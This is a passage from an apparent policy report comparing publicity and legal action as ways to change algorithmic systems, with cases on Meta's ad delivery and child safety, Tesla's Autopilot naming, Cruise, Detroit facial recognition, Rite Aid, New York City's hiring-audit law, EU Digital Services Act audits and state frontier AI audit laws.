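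The measure also leaves out most of the characteristics in the original lawsuit, in which the Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well as by race and sex. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn based on the same research, Ebadolahi notes that the measure covers only race and gender and does not consider them in combination. An ad could therefore reach a balanced mix of men and women, and of Black and white users, while still being shown to too few Black women.

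### What the lawsuit achieved that publicity had not

Publicity and the first lawsuit led Meta to restrict advertisers' targeting options, but not to rebuild the software that decided which users saw the ads. Although researchers had published evidence of biased delivery in 2019, the 2022 settlement was, according to the Justice Department, the first time Meta had agreed to change its delivery algorithms in response to a civil rights lawsuit. The settlement also set deadlines, numerical targets and regular reporting requirements, which the published audits had not secured.

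The 2019 settlement was also a legal agreement, so legal pressure alone does not explain the difference. The settlement failed to stop biased delivery largely because it dealt with the options advertisers could use, and the software could produce similar results without them. Imana and colleagues note that audit findings supported the Justice Department's legal action, so without the published audits there might have been no case, or a weaker one.

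Comparing housing advertisements with job and credit advertisements gives better evidence of what a binding target adds, because Meta extended the system to jobs and credit voluntarily, with no agreed targets. In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product advertisement three times under each of the three labels. The table shows the share of viewers who were Black.

| Label | Is Meta bound by targets? | Black share of viewers |
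|---|---|---|
| Housing | Yes | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | No | 55–60% |
| None, so the system is off | No | 60–65% |

The variance fell below the 10% limit under the housing label but stayed above it under the jobs and credit labels, where it was not much better than with the system off. The company, the advertisement and the basic technology were the same, so the binding targets are a likely explanation for the difference. However, the test used only one advertisement, and Meta may have had less time to adapt the system to jobs and credit. The test still compares a legal duty with a voluntary promise more directly than most AI cases do.

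Publicity also did not extend the remedy to education, which neither the settlement nor Meta's voluntary extension covered. In their 2024 study, Imana and colleagues paired advertisements for for-profit colleges, which have historically recruited more Black students, with advertisements for similar public colleges. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' advertisements to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in two of three pairs. The gap grew when the researchers used the colleges' own images. Some for-profit colleges leave their students with poor financial prospects, so in this case being shown more advertisements may be the harm.

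The settlement also did little for people who had already missed housing advertisements. The civil penalty went to the government, and the main terms that the Justice Department published include no compensation for users. The people affected would have been difficult to identify, since people rarely know which advertisements they did not see.

### After oversight ended

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. News and web searches found no record of an extension, or of whether Meta has since kept, weakened or switched off the system, although later court filings could contain an answer. Public reporting seems to have stopped earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* lists no review after December 2024, and the department last updated it in January 2025. Guidehouse may have continued its reviews, but the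 page does not show how Meta performed in the last 18 months of oversight.

Meta has some reasons to keep the system. It has already paid to build it, advertisers bear much of the running cost, and the Fair Housing Act still applies. But a company can switch off software more easily than a factory owner can remove a reinforced column, and outsiders might not notice. The results for jobs and credit suggest that Meta might keep the system running but reduce how much it corrects.

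Researchers could check whether the system still works as it did under the court's supervision by repeating the paired test with the same advertisements. If the housing label no longer changed who saw them, that would probably mean Meta had switched the system off. If the Black share of viewers under that label had risen from 43–44% towards 60%, the system would still be running but having less effect.

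## Other AI and platform cases with orders, settlements and licence conditions

Less than two months after its housing settlement was due to expire, Meta went on trial in California over harm to children. That case ended in a court judgment, and the others in this section ended in an order, a settlement or action against a licence. Choosing cases this way biases the comparison. Companies that give in to publicity at once, as Twitter did over its cropping algorithm, seldom reach this stage. A lawsuit that fails produces no order to study. These cases can show what legal action added where publicity had not been enough, but not how often either works.

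### Meta's own child-safety measures

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. Some contained company research suggesting that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram that November, so publicity was the only pressure on the company for about two months.

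Instagram launched its "Take a Break" feature in December 2021, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to the US Senate. The feature prompts people to close the app after they have scrolled for a while. An internal document disclosed at the trial showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to the National Law Review (2026). The states accused Mosseri of promoting the feature publicly when he had reason to know how few teenagers used it.

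Meta made a larger change in September 2024, almost a year after the states had sued, when it introduced Teen Accounts. These made teenagers' accounts private by default and restricted who could message them. Meta may have been responding to parents, the press or the lawsuit, and the timing does not show which.

In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), academic researchers, child-safety groups and Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, then used test accounts to check whether 47 of Instagram's safety features worked. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, and that only eight worked fully. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. The testers were not neutral, since several campaign for stricter rules and Béjar later testified for the states, but others can easily check whether a feature still exists.

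At the trial, Béjar said Meta's internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The lawsuit responded to publicity and also created more of it, because it brought out documents and testimony that journalists could not have compelled.

### The August 2026 judgment

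The trial began on 18 August 2026. The two sides settled on 26 August, before the fifth day of hearings, and the judge approved the agreement within hours. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

Reports of the Meta settlement differ on the number of states and the sum. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Some reports give 29, the number of states in the coalition whose case went to trial. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion. Meta will pay about $12.2 billion of that over ten years, and the rest only if certain conditions are met. Scientific American puts the first amount at $12.7 billion, perhaps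 because its figure includes separate payments for older privacy claims and the states' legal costs.

Even the maximum is affordable for Meta. The basic amount comes to about $1.2 billion a year, and the company made a profit of around $16 billion in its most recent quarter alone. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the payment was "hardly a body blow". The required changes to the product may cost Meta more:

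- Users under 18 will have a limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either.
- Meta must silence notifications to them at night and during school hours, hide counts of likes, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.
- Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
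- Within a year, it must set up a system for estimating users' ages and must develop a way to find and remove children under 13.

The time limits could send teenagers to a rival app, which raises the cost of compliance (C in the deterrence formula). The settlement addresses this by tightening the limits if other large platforms accept similar terms. The daily limit then falls to one hour, the night block grows to nine hours, and Meta pays more. NPR interprets the lower payment as protection for Meta in case its competitors refuse. In its announcement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, which it has good reason to want even at a price of several billion dollars.

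Meta and a committee of states will choose an independent auditor, who will report on whether Meta has made the changes and review its plans for correcting serious gaps. According to Hunton, executive summaries will be public. The auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Guidehouse had a narrower role when it checked Meta's figures for the Variance Reduction System.

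Some of the terms still measure the wrong thing. Meta could answer a report within six hours without removing the harmful post. The time limits protect only teenagers whom Meta recognises as teenagers, and many children register with a false date of birth. Meta has six months to make the product changes but a year to set up the age checks (PPC Land, 2026), so the limits may be easy to avoid at first. To find out how easy, an auditor would have to open test accounts, as the outside researchers did in 2025.

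The judgment also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. The National Law Review points out that the attorneys general can now act on such a statement without proving a new breach of consumer law. If Meta again promoted a feature that hardly anyone used, it could breach a court order.

It is too early to know the effects. The judgment was about six weeks old in early October 2026, and most of the product changes are not due until about the end of February 2027. Even full compliance would not prove that teenagers were sleeping better or spending less time online, because they could spend the saved hours on other apps. The settlement will fund a research foundation to study teenagers' well-being, which may help show whether they are.

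### Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies that make and sell cars in the state, and it used those licences to make Tesla change its advertising. Since 2015, Tesla had sold Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and brake but requires the driver to keep watching the road. After a driver using it died in Florida in 2016, the magazine Consumer Reports urged Tesla to drop the name because it encouraged drivers to trust the car too much, but Tesla kept the name.

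Publicity did not get Tesla to give up the name, even though anybody could see it and the customers it misled could buy another car. The name helped to sell cars, so Tesla stood to lose sales by dropping it, and many buyers evidently did not mind it.

The DMV objected to advertising that Tesla had used since May 2021, including a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department says it made its formal accusations in November 2023, although Newser reports that the department first made them in 2022. Tesla then renamed its more advanced system from "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but kept using the name "Autopilot".

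An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. According to Electrek (2026), the judge found that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to act before it would suspend the dealer licence.

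Tesla met the demand and avoided a suspension. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla had resisted critics for more than nine years, but gave way about two months after the DMV set a deadline. The smaller penalty may have been a more believable threat than closing a large factory for a month, which would have hurt thousands of workers who had nothing to do with the advertising.

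Tesla was also under pressure from outside the licence case. In August 2025 a Florida jury had ordered the company to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Electrek also describes Tesla's shift towards Full Self-Driving as "convenient", so the Autopilot name may have been worth less to the company by then. The threat of suspension is still the best explanation for the timing.

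Tesla changed its wording, which the DMV could verify by reading the company's website. The department did not report whether drivers now understand the system better or pay more attention to the road, and its order did not require Tesla to change the software.

### Cruise's driverless permits

The same department moved much faster against Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. From 2022, San Francisco officials complained that Cruise's driverless cars blocked traffic and obstructed fire engines. Another state agency nevertheless allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in August 2023.

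On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service, saying the cars were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV also said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

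The DMV was able to act within 22 days of the crash because the rules for driverless permits allow it to suspend one immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk. It had to file accusations and go through a hearing before it could suspend Tesla's licences. An agency's legal powers can therefore affect how quickly it acts as much as its willingness to use them does.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. This system change came within weeks, but nobody could find out how well it worked in ordinary driverless service. By the time General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, Cruise had returned to California only with human drivers supervising its cars. A month earlier, Cruise had admitted to federal prosecutors that it filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. The suspension removed the immediate danger,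 but the case shows how much a safety regulator can depend on evidence the company controls.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

Detroit's police force began using facial recognition in 2017 and had no written policy on it for nearly two years. Public criticism helped bring about a policy in 2019, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and barred officers from arresting anyone based on a match alone.

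The policy still let officers put the person the software had picked into a photo line-up and treat the result as further evidence. That had happened to Robert Williams, a Black man whom the software wrongly matched to a shoplifter. Police showed six photographs to a shop employee who had not been present at the theft, and she or he picked Williams. Officers arrested him in January 2020. His case became national news that June, and he sued in April 2021. In February 2023, despite the policy, the publicity and the lawsuit, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another mistaken match.

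The city settled with Williams in June 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) contains the terms. Police now need independent evidence before they put a person flagged by facial recognition in a line-up, and they cannot arrest someone on a match and a line-up alone. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. The department may not weaken these rules for four years, during which Williams can ask the court to enforce them. Officers can still use a match as a starting point for what Phil Mayor, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), called "old-fashioned police work" (Fortune, 2024).

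Use of the software then fell sharply. Police submitted 115 search requests in 2020, and ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department describes the 2025 figure as a 91% drop from 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Use had therefore hardly changed during three years of bad publicity, including two years with a lawsuit pending.

The settlement cannot explain the whole fall, however. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 50 searches by the time they settled at the end of June 2024, but they ran only 28 in the entire year, so the decline must have started earlier. The police chief had announced tighter rules in August 2023, soon after Woodruff sued, and the department may also have been preparing for the settlement. Both explanations involve legal pressure, though Woodruff's case also brought new publicity.

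Fewer searches probably mean fewer wrongful arrests. About 60% of the 2020 requests produced a possible match, giving police about 69 leads, compared with one in 2025. But the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest, so nobody can measure the change in harm directly.

The settlement also required the department's own Civil Rights Division to audit, within 180 days, every case from 2017 to August 2023 in which a facial recognition lead had preceded an arrest or a warrant. If the auditors found arrests without independent evidence, the department had to tell prosecutors, but the audit clause did not require it to publish the results or contact the people arrested. In March 2026 a police spokesperson said that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. The audit might have helped other people in Williams's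 position, but outsiders can check it less than any other part of the settlement.

### Rite Aid's hidden cameras

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that the software had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system, so few people outside the company could have objected to it at the time.

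Reuters exposed Rite Aid's facial recognition system in July 2020. Rite Aid switched off the cameras after the reporters sent it their findings and before the story appeared. The company said its decision partly reflected a wider debate in the industry. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all restricted their own facial recognition businesses the month before. Publicity, or the prospect of it, ended the practice well before any order did. The software was easy to give up because Rite Aid could run its shops without it.

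More than three years later, in December 2023, the FTC banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The order included no fine. Its terms went further than switching off the cameras, a step the company could have reversed once reporters lost interest. But Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, so the ban never had a full test.

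### How long change took and who checked it

The table counts publicity from the first prominent criticism and uses the DMV's own date for its accusations against Tesla.

| Case | Publicity before formal legal action | From legal action to change | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, child safety | About 2 years before the lawsuit | 34 months to the judgment, with most product changes still to come | An auditor chosen by Meta and the states |
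| Tesla | About 7 years | 27 months, including 2 months after the final decision | The DMV |
| Cruise | About a year | 2 days | The DMV |
| Detroit police | About 2 years | 38 months to the settlement, though searches fell earlier | The police themselves, and a court if Williams complains |
| Rite Aid | None until July 2020 | Cameras already off | The FTC, with outside assessors for data security |

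Filing a case usually produced little change. Tesla dropped "Autopilot" when it had 60 days left to keep its dealer licence, and Meta accepted time limits in the second week of a trial. Cruise stopped after it lost its permits. This fits the deterrence formula, because a company can put off an expensive change for years while the penalty is uncertain and distant. A regulator that can set an early deadline may therefore achieve more than one that can demand a larger sum after a long trial.

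### Orders that companies did not follow

Rite Aid was already under an FTC order when it used facial recognition. In 2010 it had settled charges that its pharmacies threw away customers' medical information in open bins. The settlement required an information security programme, with an outside assessment every two years. In 2023, when Rite Aid had been subject to these assessments for more than a decade, the FTC alleged that it had broken the order, partly by failing to check and document how well its suppliers protected personal data.

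Meta's case shows why a favourable audit may not be reliable. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, accepted an FTC order that required outside assessments of its privacy programme. The accounting firm PwC assessed the two years to February 2017 and found the company's privacy controls effective. During that period, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but journalists revealed the scale of the problem to the public only in 2018. The FTC then reopened its investigation, accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order, and in 2019 obtained a $5 billion penalty and stricter oversight.

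The 2012 order still gave the FTC grounds for a penalty it could not have imposed for a first offence. But the required assessments did not alert the public, and it took a press investigation to prompt enforcement. The auditor under the 2026 judgment can report directly to the attorneys general. This should help if the auditor looks for failures that Meta has not disclosed and the states are willing to return to court.

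## Laws that require audits, with weak and strong enforcement

Facebook had to have its privacy programme assessed because the Federal Trade Commission had accused it of deceiving users. Some newer laws require audits of every company that uses a certain kind of software or runs a large enough platform, even if nobody has accused it of anything. These laws don't always require companies to fix what the audits find. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers must have their hiring software audited for bias, but they can keep using it whatever the result. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to respond to their auditors' recommendations, and platforms risk heavy fines if they break the rules that the auditors check.

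### What employers in New York must do

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers employers that let software largely decide which applicants or workers advance. Every year, these employers must hire an independent auditor and publish a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell candidates that they use the software. The vendors that build it have no duties under the law, partly because many are outside the city's jurisdiction.

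The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit then reports an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

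Local Law 144 uses this calculation but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software selects women at a third of the rate for men complies if it publishes the audit and notifies candidates. The fines, from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, are for failing to audit, publish or notify, even if the software selects all groups at the same rate.

The law therefore relies on public naming for remediation. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) say it is based on the belief that transparency, reputational pressure and well-informed applicants will push employers towards fairer software. But applicants may need the job too badly to look elsewhere. They also cannot tell whether a human recruiter would treat them better, since no law requires employers to publish the biases of their staff.

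### Few published audits, but no proof of breaches

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the required audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers (5%) had published an audit and 13 (3%) a notice. The rates were similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

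These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers with identical software could truthfully give different answers about whether the law covers them. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may think its use falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The students could also have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

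Employers made full use of this discretion. Consumer Reports wrote to employers on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Most published audits cannot be shown to have caused even this much change in practice. But the change let the employer avoid the audit, and it did not help applicants in other cities.

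Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They located audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure non-compliance either. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the yearly audit, hidden it or stopped using the tool.

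### Why the published results look better than the software may be

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. The first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Wright and colleagues' reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

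Both samples probably make the software look better than it is, since employers with good results have more reason to publish them. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

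A lawyer could reasonably advise an employer to hide a bad audit. A published ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, and Local Law 144 doesn't protect employers from such lawsuits. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's highest fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and argue that a lawsuit could cost far more. The federal case they cite, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, settled for less than that fine, at $365,000. But the chance of a city fine, q in the deterrence formula, seemed close to zero. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city when they wrote their paper.

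The threat of federal enforcement has since weakened. An executive order of April 2025 cut back federal action against practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, according to Mondaq's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers*. Private lawsuits still continue. In the best known, Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday after more than a hundred rejections, and a court has provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. A Local Law 144 audit would not help them, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

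The audits can also miss bias within the categories they cover. In 83% of them, the auditors did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and left those people out of the calculation. Suppose the software selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and another x applicants are of unknown background. If all x belong to the group, its true selection rate could be anywhere between these limits:

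s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the earlier example, the software advanced 40 of 100 women. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex but were all women whom the software rejected, the rate for women falls to 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If the software selected all 50, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The proportion fell to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

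Some audits had little to do with the employer. The law lets employers pool data with other users of the same tool, so a reader often cannot tell how much of it came from the employer's own applicants. It also allows test data when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. Such an audit satisfies a reader who only checks that a document exists, but it cannot show whether the software treats real applicants fairly.

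### What auditors told researchers

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, most of them auditors. The interviewees generally liked its purpose but did not think it worked well. Those who knew how the city drafted it said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrow definition of the tools it covers. Campaigners had warned that employers could exempt themselves if software had to "substantially assist" a decision to be covered, but the city kept that requirement.

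Auditors constantly struggled to get data. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor usually holds the data and has no duty to share it. One auditor said they had to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get the data they needed. The same auditor said the city's guidance was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows of data that would make a tool look fair. Another auditor described a client that had recorded no information about gender and assumed that half its applicants were men, because half the population is.

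The interviews contain some signs of progress. Auditors said the law had prompted clients to document their systems and discuss how they used them, and some auditors advised clients on how to reduce bias. Others refused to give such advice because they thought it would compromise their independence. These changes were in policies and conversations, and the people who reported them sell audits. Groves and colleagues found no evidence that the treatment of applicants strongly influenced the audits, and the law gave auditors no way to require clients to fix problems.

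### The comptroller's review of the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

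Complaints were unlikely to reach the department. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, operators misdirected 75% of them. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had received very few complaints and had not investigated why. It could not treat the low number as evidence that employers were complying, especially since rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part.

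The department had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. None of these violations had been proved, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the sample left out employers that had published nothing, which are likely to include the law's worst offenders.

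A lack of legal power does not fully explain the difference. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely did so. When the department judged possible violations, it did not use its own investigation workbook or the expertise available from the city's technology office.

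The comptroller's review was itself an audit, and the department responded much as companies do. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, promising better training, clearer instructions for complaints and demonstrations of hiring software. It declined to find out why so few people complained, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt report that the department cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Their firm does bias audits, so it benefits if employers take the law seriously. But the department had so few ways of detecting breaches that it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

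### More staff and a new commissioner in 2026

The department became much more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes the department's plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That autumn the department also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm consumers or workers.

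The same month, the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over alleged breaches of the city's laws on delivery workers. It must also set up a system that lets workers send details of their trips directly to the department. If the department obtained similar data from job applicants, it would no longer depend on employers to declare that Local Law 144 covers them. But the DoorDash case concerned pay, and it is unclear whether the department has fined any employer under Local Law 144, so the new approach has not yet been shown to work for hiring software.

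### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, for example to children or elections, and take steps to reduce them. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to certain data. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit of their compliance with these and other duties at least once a year. Unlike the vendors in New York, they must give auditors access to the relevant data and premises.

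The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt an implementation report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but must justify the decision and describe any other steps it will take to fix the breach. It sends the audit and the implementation report to the regulators, and must publish both within three months of receiving the audit.

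The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. It can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding. If the company breaks one, the Commission can fine it for that alone, as with a consent decree.

### Cases that began before the audits

The platforms published their first audit reports in late November 2024. The Commission had already opened cases against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2023, TikTok in February 2024 and the Chinese shopping site AliExpress in March 2024. Published audits therefore cannot have prompted these cases, although later audits may have supplied evidence.

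The outcomes did concern duties that the auditors have to check. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million because its blue check marks misled users about whether an account was verified, its advertising archive was inadequate and it obstructed researchers' access to data. TikTok withdrew a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August 2024. In December 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive. AliExpress gave binding commitments in June 2025 on matters that included detecting illegal products. The Commission also preliminarily found that AliExpress had not done enough to assess and reduce the risk of such products.

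TikTok withdrew the reward scheme, a change to the product itself, less than four months after the Commission opened a case about it. It acted quickly partly because the Commission had threatened to suspend the scheme during the investigation, much as a near deadline prompted Tesla to act. The audits had not yet been published, so the withdrawal is not evidence that they lead to change.

### The complaint about box-ticking

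Critics of the European audits worry that they turn into box-ticking. Confirming that a platform has written a risk assessment is much easier than judging whether its recommendation system harms children. Because the platform chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to stick to the easier question. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and makes platforms change auditors after ten years, but until then the auditor may still want to please the platform to keep its business.

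Gerchick and colleagues describe a case from New York in which one auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They could not find a published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The best defence of box-ticking audits is that some simple checks are useful. For example, checking every year whether an advertising archive shows who paid for each advertisement makes missing information harder to ignore. The European Commission can also demand internal documents, inspect a company's premises and reach a different conclusion from the auditor, so a favourable opinion from an accommodating auditor will not protect a platform from a fine. This defence is convincing for faults that the Commission goes on to investigate, but for other faults the public and the regulators still depend on the auditor's willingness to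 look beyond the paperwork.

### Detection, penalties and the duty to remedy

The table compares how the two laws deal with a company that has a fault to hide.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | In practice, the employer | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| Who looks for breaches? | A city department, mainly after complaints | The Commission and national regulators |
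| Who receives the audit? | Anyone who can find it on the employer's website | The regulators and the public |
| What is the highest fine? | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| What must follow a bad audit? | Nothing, apart from publication | A plan to carry out the recommendations, or reasons for refusing and other measures |

Detecting violations and preventing companies from exempting themselves may matter more than the size of the fines, though the fines are the most obvious difference. A tenfold increase in New York's fines would have achieved little while the city found one problem in 32 companies and employers could exempt themselves. In the EU, a platform cannot avoid an audit by describing its business differently. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged the Commission's decision to apply the strictest rules to them, and both lost in the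 EU's General Court in 2025.

The audits also measure different things. In the EU, a negative opinion means the auditor believes the platform has broken a rule, so the platform has to change something even if it rejects the auditor's recommendation. In New York, the auditor measures a disparity that Local Law 144 permits. Any duty to reduce it comes from separate discrimination laws, which other agencies and private lawyers have to enforce.

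Other American states have so far not closed this gap by adding a duty to repair. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but its law does not require audits that would reveal such an effect. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants and workers instead of bias audits, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law lets courts and officials consider an employer's tests for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their software and act on the results. In New York, a published audit mainly gives an employer's opponents evidence.

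## What the comparison implies for mandatory frontier AI audits

Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring frontier AI developers to undergo audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law, SB 315, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. Like New York City's law on hiring software, SB 315 does not require companies to fix what the auditor finds.

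### What the laws attach to a finding

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each developer to publish and follow a framework of its own written rules for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and the Act's disclosure rules, and may recommend improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, but it does not have to adopt the recommendations or respond to them.

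An audit finding could still lead to a penalty, because a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, and the audit report would help the attorney general prove the breach. But instead of fixing the fault, the developer could remove the promise it broke from the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The change would not excuse the earlier breach.

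New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar frameworks but no audit. Earlier drafts required an audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets the same maximum penalties as Illinois. New York had first planned penalties ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

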